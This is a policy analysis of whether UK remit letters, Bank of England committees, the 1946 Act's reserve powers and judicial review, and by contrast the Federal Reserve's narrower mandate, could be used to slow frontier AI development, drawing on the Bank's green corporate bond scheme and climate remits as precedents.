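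The Bank had launched the scheme in 2016 to reduce companies' borrowing costs, and the MPC wanted it to hold £20 billion of bonds. According to the Bank of England's *Greening our Corporate Bond Purchase Scheme (CBPS)*, the Bank published a discussion paper in May 2021 and then adopted four tools:

- Targets. The Bank aimed to cut the average carbon intensity of its holdings by 25% by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2050.
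- Eligibility. It stopped buying bonds from any company that earned revenue from mining thermal coal. A company that burned such coal could stay eligible if it invested in no new plants without carbon capture, planned to stop using coal in the UK by 2025 and worldwide by 2030, cut its emissions on a suitable path and got at least 20% of its energy from renewables. Energy and water companies also had to publish a target for reducing emissions.
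- Tilting. Among eligible companies, the Bank favoured those with better climate scores. It scored them on current emissions, past reductions, climate disclosure and whether they had a published and independently verified target.
- Escalation. The Bank planned to tighten its requirements each year, and could stop buying a company's bonds or sell those it held.

The Bank carried out the tilt by being willing to pay more for bonds from companies with better climate scores. Investors offered bonds to the Bank at auction, stating how much more each would yield than a comparable UK government bond. For each bond, the Bank privately set the smallest extra yield it would accept. Because a bond's price falls as its yield rises, this minimum limited the price the Bank would pay. Suppose two supermarkets had equally safe bonds, but the Bank required at least 0.9 percentage points of extra yield on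 bonds from the one with the better climate score and at least 1.0 on the other's. Investors could then sell the first company's bonds to the Bank at a higher price, which would help that company borrow more cheaply.

The Bank tilted its purchases within sectors and kept each sector's share of the portfolio close to its share of the market. It worried that if climate-conscious investors abandoned all high-emitting companies, they would lose influence over the businesses that most needed to change. A similar tilt for AI would favour a cautious developer over a reckless one, but the sector would get as much money as before.

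Campaigners thought the scheme was too lenient. In Positive Money's *Bank of England announces plan to green corporate bond purchases* (2021), the economist David Barmes asked why the Bank had excluded coal but apparently would keep buying bonds from Shell and BP if they disclosed their climate risks and targets. He also objected that its emissions measure left out Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and from customers using its products. For an oil company, these include the emissions from burning the fuel it sells. *An environmental mandate, now what?* compared the Bank's scheme with alternatives and included a way to classify bonds by activity.

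### How much of a precedent is it?

The green purchases were small and brief. The first auction took place on 24 November 2021, when the Bank needed only about £550 million of bonds to bring its holdings back to £20 billion. In February 2022, because of economic conditions, the MPC decided to stop replacing bonds that matured and to begin selling the rest. The Bank had disposed of the whole portfolio by April 2024, before the date of its first emissions target. Because monetary policy took priority, the green purchases ended once it no longer required the Bank to hold corporate bonds.

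The scheme is still a stronger precedent for acting on a secondary objective than the ECB's climate measures, because the Bank of England relied mainly on what the chancellor had specified rather than, as the ECB did, on price stability and financial risk. The Bank's supporting argument was that market prices seemed to underestimate climate risks. Sunak's letter therefore led the Bank to treat some companies less favourably without any new Act of Parliament.

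But the Bank only changed the composition of a portfolio that the MPC already wanted for monetary reasons. It did not start buying or selling bonds for climate reasons, so the scheme did not test whether the MPC may act on its secondary objective alone. The same approach could justify avoiding AI companies' bonds only if the MPC had some other reason to buy corporate bonds.

In his remit letter, Sunak also said he expected the MPC to agree suitable governance arrangements with the government if it used unconventional tools in particular markets in a way that affected who received credit. An MPC that proposed to steer credit away from AI companies would therefore have to work with the Treasury on how to account for the policy.

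### When later chancellors changed the emphasis

Sunak had written to the FPC about climate as well. Green Alliance (2024), an environmental think tank, quotes his request that the committee act "to align private sector financial flows with environmentally sustainable and resilient growth". He was asking the FPC to help move money towards a goal, which went beyond protecting banks from climate-related losses.

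The Independent reported that in November 2023 the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, took climate change off the list of four priorities he gave the FPC. But in the same letter, HM Treasury's *Financial Policy Committee remit and recommendations* (2023), he asked the committee to continue treating risks from climate change and the transition to net zero as relevant to its primary objective. Positive Money noted that the MPC's remit still included "delivering Net Zero".

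The change affected how the Bank used its staff. A spokesperson told The Sunday Post that the new letter put less emphasis on work with the government on net zero "in areas less intrinsic to its objectives". In February 2024 Andrew Bailey told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the Bank had tried to slim down its climate work. According to CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, he said the Bank had moved resources to operational and cyber risks. Hunt had removed only the part of the letter about redirecting finance, although CETEx says he removed climate change from it.

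After Labour won the general election in July 2024, Rachel Reeves restored some of the emphasis on climate. Her 2024 letter asked the FPC to consider how climate risks could affect financial stability in the near and long term, as quoted in a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Rigby, 2025, *Carbon Emissions*). Rigby had said in an earlier answer (2025, *Climate Change and Renewable Energy*) that the remits of the MPC, FPC and PRC all described accelerating the transition to net zero as part of the government's economic strategy.

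The Bank's strategy did not follow the letters closely. In its climate disclosure, the Bank of England (2024) still listed five aims, including support for an orderly transition to net zero across the economy. A year later, after Reeves had written her first letters, the Bank of England (2025) listed only three. Two concerned resilience to climate risks, and the third was to understand how climate change affected the economy. The Bank said this strategy reflected the chancellor's letters, but it had dropped the aim of supporting the transition while Reeves was asking for a faster transition.

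The end of the bond scheme probably helps explain the difference. The MPC still had to support the government's climate policy, but the Bank no longer had a corporate bond portfolio it could adjust for that purpose. In a June 2026 letter to the Lords committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that climate policy and action to meet the UK's climate targets were the government's responsibility.

### The complaint about crowded remits

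In November 2023, a few days after Hunt's letter, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee criticised the Bank's growing list of responsibilities and wanted the government to trim its remit. According to Net Zero Watch's *Lord Frost calls for Bank of England climate role to go*, many of the committee's witnesses singled out climate change as a problem. In its report, the committee warned of "jeopardising the Bank's ability to prioritise its primary objectives". Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against net zero policies, used the report to argue that the Bank should lose its climate role altogether.

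A Treasury minister gave the government's reply in a Lords debate in May 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024). She said the secondary objectives were clearly subject to price and financial stability, and that the government had simplified the FPC's remit. She defended keeping climate change in the letters but thought expanding them again, as Labour's spokesman Lord Livermore wanted, would be unhelpful.

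Ranking the objectives resolves only part of the complaint, because the MPC can put inflation first in every decision and still spend staff time on other subjects. Bailey's account of moving resources from climate to cyber risks shows that secondary goals compete for attention, but not that they made inflation worse. Critics of a crowded remit could cite UK inflation, which reached 11.1% in October 2022, but the greener bond purchases were too small to have had much influence on it. Adding AI to a remit letter would similarly take up staff time, especially if the Bank had to hire people who could judge how dangerous a model was.

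### Growth and home ownership

In her letter of 14 November 2024, HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2024), Reeves called growth the government's "number one priority". The FPC welcomed her recommendations that December, in the Bank of England's *Response from the Financial Policy Committee* (2024). It welcomed the next set with the same phrase a year later, so a welcome is poor evidence that a letter changed the committee's mind.

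The FPC loosened its limit on large mortgages between those two letters. In her November 2025 letter, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, Reeves said the change would help thousands more working people become homeowners. She also asked the FPC to support wider home ownership, as part of a policy that included building 1.5 million homes.

Healey asked for more in October 2026, writing in a letter published by HM Treasury that the FPC "should target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability". He wanted it to consider how its limit on large mortgages could better support this. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), a lawyers' summary, describes the request as a recommendation about the direction of the committee's work, not an announcement of a new lending limit. The FPC still has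 to decide how much more households can safely borrow.

Chancellors have encouraged the FPC's review of bank capital in a similar way. Reeves welcomed the review in 2025, and Healey asked the FPC to deliver its proposed reforms as quickly as possible. He also wanted further proposals on overlapping requirements for banks' UK lending. Four weeks later, the Bank of England described the review as complete in its November report. Healey's letter came too late to have caused the review, though pressure from two chancellors may have affected its pace or scope.

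These requests were easier for the FPC to accept than a request to slow AI would be. They concerned rules the committee was already reviewing, and they were requests to allow more lending, which fits the growth objective in the Act.

### New Zealand's direction on house prices

In February 2021, when house prices were rising fast, New Zealand's finance minister, Grant Robertson, directed the Reserve Bank to have regard to the government's housing policy when it regulated the financial system. He used a power in the country's 1989 central banking law. The housing policy was to support more sustainable house prices, partly by reducing demand from investors. Robertson also changed the remit of the bank's monetary policy committee to require it to assess how its decisions affected that policy.

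The direction was binding but imposed only a have-regard duty, and the Reserve Bank's inflation and employment targets did not change. The committee added assessments of house prices to its published work. The Reserve Bank also tightened limits on lending to property investors, but it had announced those limits about two weeks before Robertson issued the direction. He had raised the subject publicly in November 2020, so political pressure may still have influenced the decision. Ministers later removed the house-price requirement from the committee's remit.

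A UK chancellor could not use a remit letter to issue a direction like Robertson's. His example also suggests that a stronger legal instrument need not have a stronger effect. He directed the Reserve Bank only to consider his policy, so the bank remained free to decide how much weight to give it.

### How AI entered the letters

In November 2025 Reeves mentioned AI in two parts of her letter to the FPC. In part B, on matters relevant to financial stability, she listed it under "non-financial risks", together with cyber attacks and computer system failures. In part C, on supporting economic policy, she included the "safe adoption" of AI in the government's ten-year plan for the financial sector. The FPC thus had to consider AI as a possible threat to stability while Reeves also recommended that it support adoption.

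On 28 January 2026 the chancellor and the technology and business ministers sent a joint letter about AI-driven innovation. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, and Sam Woods, then the PRA's chief executive, replied for the two institutions on 1 April in *The Bank Of England And The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's Response* (Breeden and Woods, 2026). The ministers' letter was not one of the annual remit letters, so it could not change what any committee's secondary objective covered.

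On the same day, Breeden detailed the Bank's approach in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge and wrote that the Bank was promoting responsible adoption. She said that, given its statutory objectives, the Bank wanted adoption to contribute to innovation, competition and growth while keeping the financial system sound.

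Much of the work she described had begun before the ministers wrote. In April 2025 the FPC identified four areas to watch, including the use of AI in lending decisions and the operational risks of relying on AI providers. In late 2025 the Bank held three meetings with banks and insurers to learn what was holding back their use of AI and how the Bank could help. The MPs also wanted stress tests specific to AI. Breeden agreed that such tests could be valuable, but said the Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios that would feed into its broader stress testing.

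Healey's letter of October 2026 widened the FPC's AI brief beyond Reeves's 2025 request, which had concerned the effects of using AI. According to Legal 500, he asked it to consider risks from frontier models and from agentic applications, which can carry out tasks with little human supervision. He also asked about the financing of AI investment and its interaction with credit markets.

Healey's request on AI appears to belong in part B, with the risks to financial stability. Legal 500 describes it after the resilience of government bond markets and before climate risks, much as Reeves's letter put emerging technologies just before climate. Part A, where Healey specified the government's economic policy, mentions net zero twice but does not mention AI. The FPC therefore still had to support the climate transition as economic policy, while on AI Healey asked it to examine dangers to the financial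 system.

In his covering letter, he justified examining the risks by writing that AI would transform the economy and that understanding its risks was "critical to fostering its safe adoption". He also asked the FPC to support the financial services strategy in which Reeves had included AI adoption. ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026) summarises the remit he sent the MPC that day as concentrating on inflation, energy prices and growth, and mentions no request about AI.

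On AI, the chancellor seems to have followed the committee's lead. In 2025, the FPC had drawn attention to AI companies' growing debts. According to the Bank of England, the committee asked in spring 2026 for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. By July, the Bank was warning that AI companies' use of credit markets had accelerated rapidly and that advances in frontier AI had increased cyber risks. Healey's letter welcomed the FPC's focus on AI in its recently updated priorities. The committee returned to these subjects in November, but it would probably have done so without his letter.

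## Could a Chancellor ask for slower AI in the next remit letter?

In October 2026 Healey asked the FPC to examine the risks of AI, but he did not ask any committee to help slow it down. A chancellor who wanted that could add a passage like this one, which is invented:

> The government's economic policy includes slowing frontier AI development, to give workers and businesses time to adapt and independent evaluators time to test new models. Subject to its primary objective, the Committee should support this policy by considering how the financial system funds the training of frontier models.

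The first sentence specifies a policy, which the MPC and FPC would have to accept as the government's. The second is a recommendation, which the FPC could decline if it gave reasons. It would have no statutory effect on the MPC, because the Act does not provide for recommendations to that committee. The PRC could only treat the whole passage as a recommendation.

### Is a slower pace of AI "economic policy"?

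The chancellor may specify what the government's economic policy "is to be taken to be", in the words of HM Treasury's October letter. That wording favours the Treasury, but the policy must still be economic.

Healey has already made a large part of the case that slowing AI would count as economic policy. He told the Labour Party conference that AI was "a general purpose technology that will simply transform our society at every level", according to techUK's *Chancellor's Speech at Labour Party Conference* (2026). If he is right, the speed of AI development affects jobs, wages and investment. Chancellors have also specified net zero as part of their economic strategy since 2021, although its main purpose is environmental.

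However, ministers have mostly given other reasons for worrying about frontier AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A chancellor who gave only that reason would be describing a safety policy.

A court might examine whether a policy that a chancellor called economic really was. In the Pergau Dam case of 1994, the foreign secretary had paid for a dam in Malaysia under a power to fund other countries' economic development. Officials had advised him that the project was uneconomic, and the High Court held the funding unlawful because the Act required sound development. A chancellor would therefore want evidence that a slower pace served an economic purpose. Some may come from research into how AI will reshape jobs and industry, for which Healey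 has promised £10 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). With such evidence, the invented passage would probably qualify as economic policy.

### The MPC would have almost nothing to use

The MPC already had reason to raise interest rates, its main instrument. Milliken and Seers (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank raised rates in October for the first time in more than three years and expected inflation to approach 5% in 2027. Higher rates also make borrowing more expensive for AI companies, but the MPC would be raising them to control inflation.

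To slow AI any further, the Bank would have to set the rate higher than its inflation target required. That could push inflation below target, so the primary objective would rule it out. It would also add to mortgage costs, which the Bank already expected to rise for 6.5 million households within three years, by a median of £100 a month. An American developer that borrows in dollars would hardly be affected.

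The MPC could leave AI developers out of a new programme of corporate bond purchases, much as the Bank left out coal miners. But central banks buy bonds to lower borrowing costs, and the MPC is trying to raise them.

### What the FPC could do

The FPC has a more suitable power. It could recommend, without a Treasury order, that the PRA raise capital requirements on loans that fund the training of frontier models.

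Suppose the change doubled the owners' money behind a £100 million loan from £10 million to £20 million. If owners expected a return six percentage points above what the bank paid for its other funding, the bank would need another £600,000 a year. It could recover this by adding 0.6 percentage points to the loan's interest rate. That is enough to influence a marginal project, but a developer with other sources of money could avoid the bank.

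Banks would also have trouble identifying the loans. A data centre can train new models or run existing ones. The Bank of England noted in its July *Financial Stability Report* that most AI debt issued so far had paid for buildings and facilities rather than the chips inside them, and a bank that lends against a building may not know what the tenants will train there.

The FPC's primary objective probably leaves room for a gradual increase. Slower borrowing could help financial stability, since the committee worries about how quickly AI debt is growing. A sudden restriction would be riskier, especially if other countries joined in. In July, the Bank's staff modelled a loss of confidence in AI that cut American share prices by 45% over six quarters. UK GDP fell by 2.2 percentage points in that scenario. UK banks had already passed stress tests at least as severe, but if the FPC helped cause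 such a fall, it would struggle to explain how it had put stability first.

The section 9C growth limit would matter more for a broad measure. A surcharge on loans to a few frontier developers would probably still comply, but one on all data-centre lending would be harder to defend. The UK has the largest data-centre pipeline in Europe, and in its July report the FPC cited its secondary objective as a reason to remove obstacles to long-term investment of this kind. LBC's *AI and robotics ‘critical’ for faster growth in UK economy* reports that Bailey, who chairs the FPC, called AI and robotics a "critical source" of the faster growth that Britain needs.

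The committee would have to explain why it was now discouraging some of that investment. Healey has also asked it to back its proposals, wherever practicable, with quantitative analysis that includes the costs to businesses, according to Legal 500.

### How much AI borrowing passes through Britain?

Most of the borrowing would be beyond the FPC's reach. The largest share is in investment-grade US dollar corporate bonds. The five hyperscalers accounted for over 15% of new issuance in that market between January and early May 2026, according to the Bank of England's July report. Investors anywhere can buy these bonds, and British capital requirements apply only to the banks the PRA supervises.

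Private credit is growing too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that private credit provided 34% of the financing for AI investment in 2025, up from 9% in 2024. The funds that make these loans do not have to meet bank capital requirements, though some borrow from banks.

None of these figures separates out lending by UK banks, and the banks may not know the full amount. The Bank warned in July that financial firms might struggle to identify all their direct and indirect exposures to AI companies. Katharine Braddick, the deputy governor responsible for bank supervision, said in November that keeping the financial system resilient to a loss of confidence in AI was "a very live part of our supervision", as Milliken and Seers report.

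Hyperscalers can also borrow in many places. Bloomberg counted their bonds in nine currencies in 2026. A hyperscaler that found British lenders too expensive could borrow more in another currency or sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised just under $85 billion in the second quarter. The FPC could have more influence over data centres in Britain that depend on local banks. But the government wants those data centres, and many will run existing models rather than train new ones.

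### Would a Treasury order count as new legislation?

If the PRA declined the FPC's recommendation, the FPC might want to issue a direction instead. To issue one covering ordinary loans to AI developers, it would first need a new Treasury order, which both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve.

An order of this kind is secondary legislation, which a minister makes under a power in an existing Act. It is new legislation in the ordinary sense, since it changes the law and Parliament votes on it, but it would not require a new Act. Parliament could normally accept or reject the draft but not amend it. So existing Acts could authorise an FPC direction on AI lending, but a remit letter alone could not.

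The distinction also matters in court, because judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament but can quash an order that goes beyond the power in the Act. A developer would argue that Parliament created macroprudential measures to protect the financial system. The Treasury could reply that the FPC must also use its functions to support the government's economic policy. The order would be much safer from challenge if it also addressed a real risk to the financial system.

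### The PRC could weigh the request but not adopt the goal

The PRC would have to respond to the invented passage, but it could still raise capital requirements only for a reason connected with the safety of banks or insurers.

That reason would be hardest to find for the richest companies. Most hyperscalers have low debt and credit ratings of AA- or above, according to the Bank's July report. A risk-based surcharge would fall mainly on weaker borrowers, such as a small data-centre company with one large tenant. The PRC could lawfully require more capital for those loans, but the leading developers might gain if their smaller competitors could no longer borrow.

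### Treasury directions under the 1946 Act

A chancellor who disliked these answers might look for a power to give orders. Section 4 of the *Bank of England Act 1946*, which brought the Bank into public ownership, is still in force. It lets the Treasury direct the Bank, and it lets the Bank direct commercial banks with the Treasury's authorisation.

After consulting the governor, the Treasury may give the Bank any directions it thinks "necessary in the public interest" under section 4(1). Parliament has since excluded from this power monetary policy (1998), the Bank's functions as the PRA (2017) and its functions relating to certain clearing houses and securities depositories (2024). The Treasury therefore cannot use section 4(1) to order an interest rate rise or a PRA surcharge on AI loans.

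The exceptions do not mention the FPC. A chancellor could argue that Parliament has amended the list twice since creating the committee, and would have added it if Parliament had wanted to protect it. But Parliament also wrote detailed rules for the FPC, under which the Treasury can only make recommendations on how the committee pursues its objectives. Courts are usually reluctant to let an older general power override a later, more specific scheme, so section 4(1) would not be a safe way around those rules.

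Section 4(3) looks more promising. It lets the Bank make recommendations to bankers if it thinks this necessary in the public interest and, with the Treasury's authorisation, direct "any banker" to follow them. In principle, the Bank could recommend that bankers stop financing the training of frontier models and then direct them to comply.

Andrew Hewitt (2026) traces the history of these powers in *A balancing act in public ownership*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, and writes that the reserve powers "have never been used". No court has therefore had to decide how far a direction could go.

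The wording of section 4(3) supports a wide reading, because the Act does not define "public interest" and the exceptions for monetary policy and the PRA appear only in section 4(1). People at the time also expected the government to influence who received credit. Hewitt quotes a *Financial Times* leader from the day of nationalisation saying that the government meant to govern "the direction as well as the volume of credit".

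Opponents would first point out that the section bars the Bank from making a request or recommendation about the affairs of "any particular customer" of a banker. A recommendation about all frontier developers would not name anyone, but so few companies train frontier models that everyone would know which customers the Bank meant. A broader category would satisfy this limit more easily, but the Bank would then obstruct more ordinary AI investment.

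They could also cite a clause that never reached Parliament. In 1945 the governor, Lord Catto, persuaded the Treasury to leave out of the bill a power to regulate the mix of assets that banks held, because he thought it would put all banks under public control. This suggests that the government did not mean to give the Bank detailed control of lending. It is weaker evidence of what Parliament intended, because MPs voted on a bill without the clause.

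The chancellor would face practical obstacles as well:

- The Bank itself must think the recommendation necessary. The Treasury could try to order one under section 4(1), but it is doubtful that it could direct the Bank to hold an opinion.
- The power covers only those banking businesses that the Treasury has declared by order to be "bankers". A private credit fund or a pension fund that buys bonds is unlikely to qualify.
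- Before it authorises a direction, the Treasury must let the banker concerned, or a representative, make its case.

A court might also read the general words narrowly. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Supreme Court quashed orders under which the Treasury had frozen the assets of terrorism suspects. The Treasury had relied on broad wording in another 1946 Act, the United Nations Act, but the court held that the wording did not authorise such a serious interference with basic rights. Restricting a company's access to loans is much less severe, but a judge would probably still expect clearer words before accepting that a power unused for 80 years let the Treasury cut off finance to an industry.

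The Bank could probably use section 4(3) to make a general recommendation that banks be cautious about funding frontier training. A compulsory ban aimed at a handful of developers would be much more likely to fail.

### How a court would review the letter and the response

A developer or bank could challenge these steps through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise. The challenger would have to bring the claim promptly, and normally within three months.

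The letter itself would be open to legal challenge if the Treasury used a recommendation to rewrite a committee's objectives. In *Laker Airways v Department of Trade* (1977), a minister issued guidance to the aviation regulator that would have stopped a cheap transatlantic service from competing with British Airways. The Court of Appeal held that he could not use guidance to contradict the regulator's statutory objectives. A recommendation that the PRC ignore competitiveness whenever it dealt with AI would have the same defect. The invented passage avoids this by leaving the primary objective in place.

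In a more recent case, *Palestine Solidarity Campaign* (2020), ministers had issued guidance telling local government pension funds not to adopt investment policies that conflicted with UK foreign or defence policy. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the guidance went beyond the minister's power, which concerned how the funds should make investment decisions. Parliament changed the law two years later. The Treasury has a stronger legal position with the MPC and FPC, because the 1998 Act expressly requires them to support the government's economic policy. Its position is weaker with the PRC.

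A committee would also have to make its own decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the High Court overturned a housing minister's refusal of planning permission because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An FPC that raised capital requirements only because the chancellor wanted it to would make the same mistake. Its minutes would need to show that members had themselves considered stability, growth and the likely effect on AI development.

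Proper purpose is a separate requirement. Since *Padfield* (1968), courts have held that ministers and public bodies must use a power to promote the policy and objects of the Act that confers it. Supporting the government's economic policy is one of the FPC's objectives but not one of the PRA's. Suppose the PRA calculated that AI loans needed 12% capital to be safe, but set the requirement at 20% to please the chancellor. A court could quash the requirement because the PRA had chosen the higher figure for a purpose outside its objectives.

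Public bodies must also consider what the law makes relevant and disregard what it makes irrelevant. In *Fewings* (1995), the Court of Appeal ruled against a council that had banned stag hunting on its land because councillors thought it cruel. The statute required them to consider whether the ban would benefit their area, and they had not done so. The PRC would make the same mistake if it discussed only the dangers of superintelligence and not the safety of banks.

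The rationality requirement gives a committee more freedom, because under the *Wednesbury* test of 1948 a court finds a decision irrational only if no reasonable authority could have made it. Judges tend to be cautious about overruling experts' financial forecasts, so they might accept that more expensive credit would slow AI slightly. They would be less likely to accept arbitrary distinctions. In 2009 the Treasury ordered UK financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out that bank when others posed comparable risks. The Act in that case expressly required proportionality, so the test was stricter than *Wednesbury*. But a committee that penalised loans to one AI developer and spared its closest competitor should expect a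 similar challenge.

### Would this government send such a letter?

Burnham has become much more worried about AI since he took office in July. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that AI had then seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him. By 30 November he was warning MPs that the world had reached a "tipping point". He told them the government's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he has also acknowledged the existing approach may not always be enough.

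His proposals nevertheless do not include slowing AI. He wants countries to agree on human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. Agreement on these might delay some models while evaluators test them, but the Prime Minister's Office announced no limit on training. It did announce a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, that will also look for ways to benefit from the technology.

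Healey's Budget similarly put money into AI security, but also into British AI companies and chip design. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan rejected both refusing to build AI and leaving it to the "tech barons". A chancellor who specified slower AI would have to reconcile it with this programme and with growth, which Healey's October letter made the central aim of economic policy.

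The government could also act more directly by asking Parliament for powers to restrict or halt the deployment of AI models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in UK law. A remit letter might appeal to ministers who could not find time for a bill. But the committee noted that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and a British capital requirement would have little effect on those companies.

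An international agreement is the most likely thing to change the chancellor's calculation. Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, and the Treasury sent its last three FPC letters at about the same time of year, in October or November. If the leaders agreed to limit frontier training, a chancellor could specify that agreement as economic policy and ask the FPC to help. Without such an agreement, the chancellor is more likely to use the 2027 letter to ask again for safe adoption and close monitoring of AI debt.

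## What does the Federal Reserve's narrower mandate allow?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) can raise interest rates to fight inflation, which may slow AI investment along with much else, but none of its goals would let it make a decision in order to slow AI. A British chancellor could at least write slower AI into the economic policy that the Bank of England must support, but no American official can do the same with the Fed, because Congress never gave it a duty to support the government's policy.

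Two bodies make most of the Fed's decisions. The Board of Governors writes the rules for bank supervision. The president nominates its seven members, and the Senate confirms them. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. It consists of the seven governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents.

### Employment, prices and the economy's potential

The Federal Reserve's mandate for monetary policy is a single sentence in *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*. The Board and the FOMC "shall maintain long run growth of the monetary and credit aggregates" (the total amounts of money and lending). That growth must match the "economy's long run potential to increase production" and promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates".

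The wording reflects the view of many economists in the 1970s that a central bank should control inflation by controlling the money supply. The Richmond Fed (2011) traces the wording to a 1975 congressional resolution, which Congress wrote into the Federal Reserve Act two years later. The FOMC now works mainly through a short-term interest rate.

People usually call the Federal Reserve's mandate a dual mandate, although it lists three goals. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains that the third, moderate long-term interest rates, should follow once employment is high and prices are stable. Congress did not rank the goals or define them in numbers. The FOMC chose its 2% inflation target in 2012, whereas the UK Treasury sets the Bank of England's. In January 2026, the FOMC reaffirmed its interpretation of the mandate in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals*.

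The phrase about potential makes section 2A an awkward basis for slowing AI. If AI lets the economy produce more, money and credit should grow faster to match. The Fed has no duty to increase that potential, so it does not have to promote AI. But if it restricted AI to hold back growth, it would reduce the potential it is supposed to accommodate.

The employment goal looks more promising, since AI might put many people out of work. However, the Fed normally responds to unemployment by lowering interest rates, which would also make data centres cheaper to finance. If it raised rates to hold back AI, it would reduce employment in construction and other industries that depend on credit.

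Price stability gives the Fed a better reason to do something that slows AI. Data centres' demand for chips, electricity and copper has pushed up prices. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that many Fed officials blame the build-out for faster inflation, and that many signalled support for further rate increases after the October figures. A one-percentage-point rate rise would add $100 million a year to the cost of a new $10 billion loan if lenders passed it on in full. But the Fed would have no reason to keep rates high once inflation was under control, however fast AI was advancing.

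### Nobody can send the Fed a remit letter

In *The Federal Reserve's Mandates* (2023), David Zaring and Jeffery Zhang, who teach law at Wharton and the University of Michigan, examine whether the Fed could take on new goals. They point out that the Fed doesn't have to support the president's economic policy or take direction from the president or the Treasury secretary. Some lawyers argue that it is not allowed to take such direction. The Fed's independence in monetary policy is usually dated to a 1951 agreement with the Treasury, although the agreement did not expressly guarantee that independence.

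If the Treasury secretary wrote to the Fed asking it to support slower AI, the letter would not change the Fed's mandate or oblige it to help. The FOMC could treat the letter as information about the government's plans, and might change its forecasts if it expected a law to reduce investment.

A president has more influence over bank supervision than over monetary policy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant regulations for White House review. He exempted monetary policy but included the Fed's regulation and supervision of banks. He later nominated Kevin Warsh as Fed chairman. At his confirmation hearing, Warsh told senators that Fed officials were not entitled to the same special deference in bank supervision as in monetary policy, and promised to work with the administration on non-monetary matters (Warsh 2026, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*).

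This lets the White House push for a banking rule or delay one, but an executive order cannot add an objective to an Act of Congress. If the president wanted loans to AI developers to cost more, the Fed would still have to justify that under its existing powers over unsafe banks and systemic risk.

### The link that Congress removed

For about two decades, the Fed had to discuss the president's economic goals. The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, or Humphrey-Hawkins Act, required the president to publish numerical goals for employment, production, real income, productivity and prices. Congress wanted unemployment cut to 4% and inflation to 3% by 1983.

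The Act also amended section 2A to require the Fed to report its planned ranges for money and credit growth to Congress twice a year. The Fed had to explain how these plans related to the president's short-term goals and to any goals that Congress had approved.

The Fed had to explain how its plans related to the president's goals, but it did not have to pursue those goals. It could also depart from its plans if conditions changed, as long as it gave reasons. A president who wanted to slow AI might have published lower goals for productivity and investment. The Fed would have had to comment on them and could then have carried on as before.

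The reports became less useful as money growth stopped being a reliable guide to inflation. In 2000 Congress removed the reporting provisions from section 2A, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates* (2021). It replaced them with section 2B, which still requires the Fed to report and testify twice a year on monetary policy and the economy, but not to relate its plans to the president's goals. Anyone who argued today that the Fed had an implied duty to support government policy would have to explain why Congress dropped even this weak requirement.

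### The Fed's retreat from climate work

Politicians of both parties have tried to get the Fed to pursue other goals. Zaring and Zhang note that Democratic senators wanted it to address climate change and racial gaps in employment and wages, while Republicans wanted it to make banks finance oil companies and gun manufacturers. If the Fed could extend its own mandate to restrict lending to one industry, a later Board could use the same argument to promote that industry.

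In a speech in Stockholm on 10 January 2023, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said it would be inappropriate to use monetary policy or bank supervision to promote a greener economy without explicit legislation. He said the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker" and that elected politicians should decide climate policy. Congress had made the Fed independent so that it could pursue a few defined goals without short-term political pressure, and he thought taking on other goals, however worthy, would weaken the case for that independence.

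Powell accepted a narrow responsibility for climate-related financial risks, because supervisors expect banks to understand and manage any material risk. His reasoning applies easily to AI. The Fed could ask whether a bank had lent too much to data centres, but it would need a new law to try to reduce their number.

A week after the speech, the Fed began a climate exercise with six of the largest American banks. The banks estimated how a severe hurricane in the north-east would affect their property loans, and how a transition to net zero emissions by 2050 would affect their corporate and commercial property loans. According to Zaring and Zhang, the Fed had promised when it announced the exercise in 2022 that it would have no consequences for capital or supervision. The Fed published the results in May 2024 and reported that the banks had struggled with missing data and untested models.

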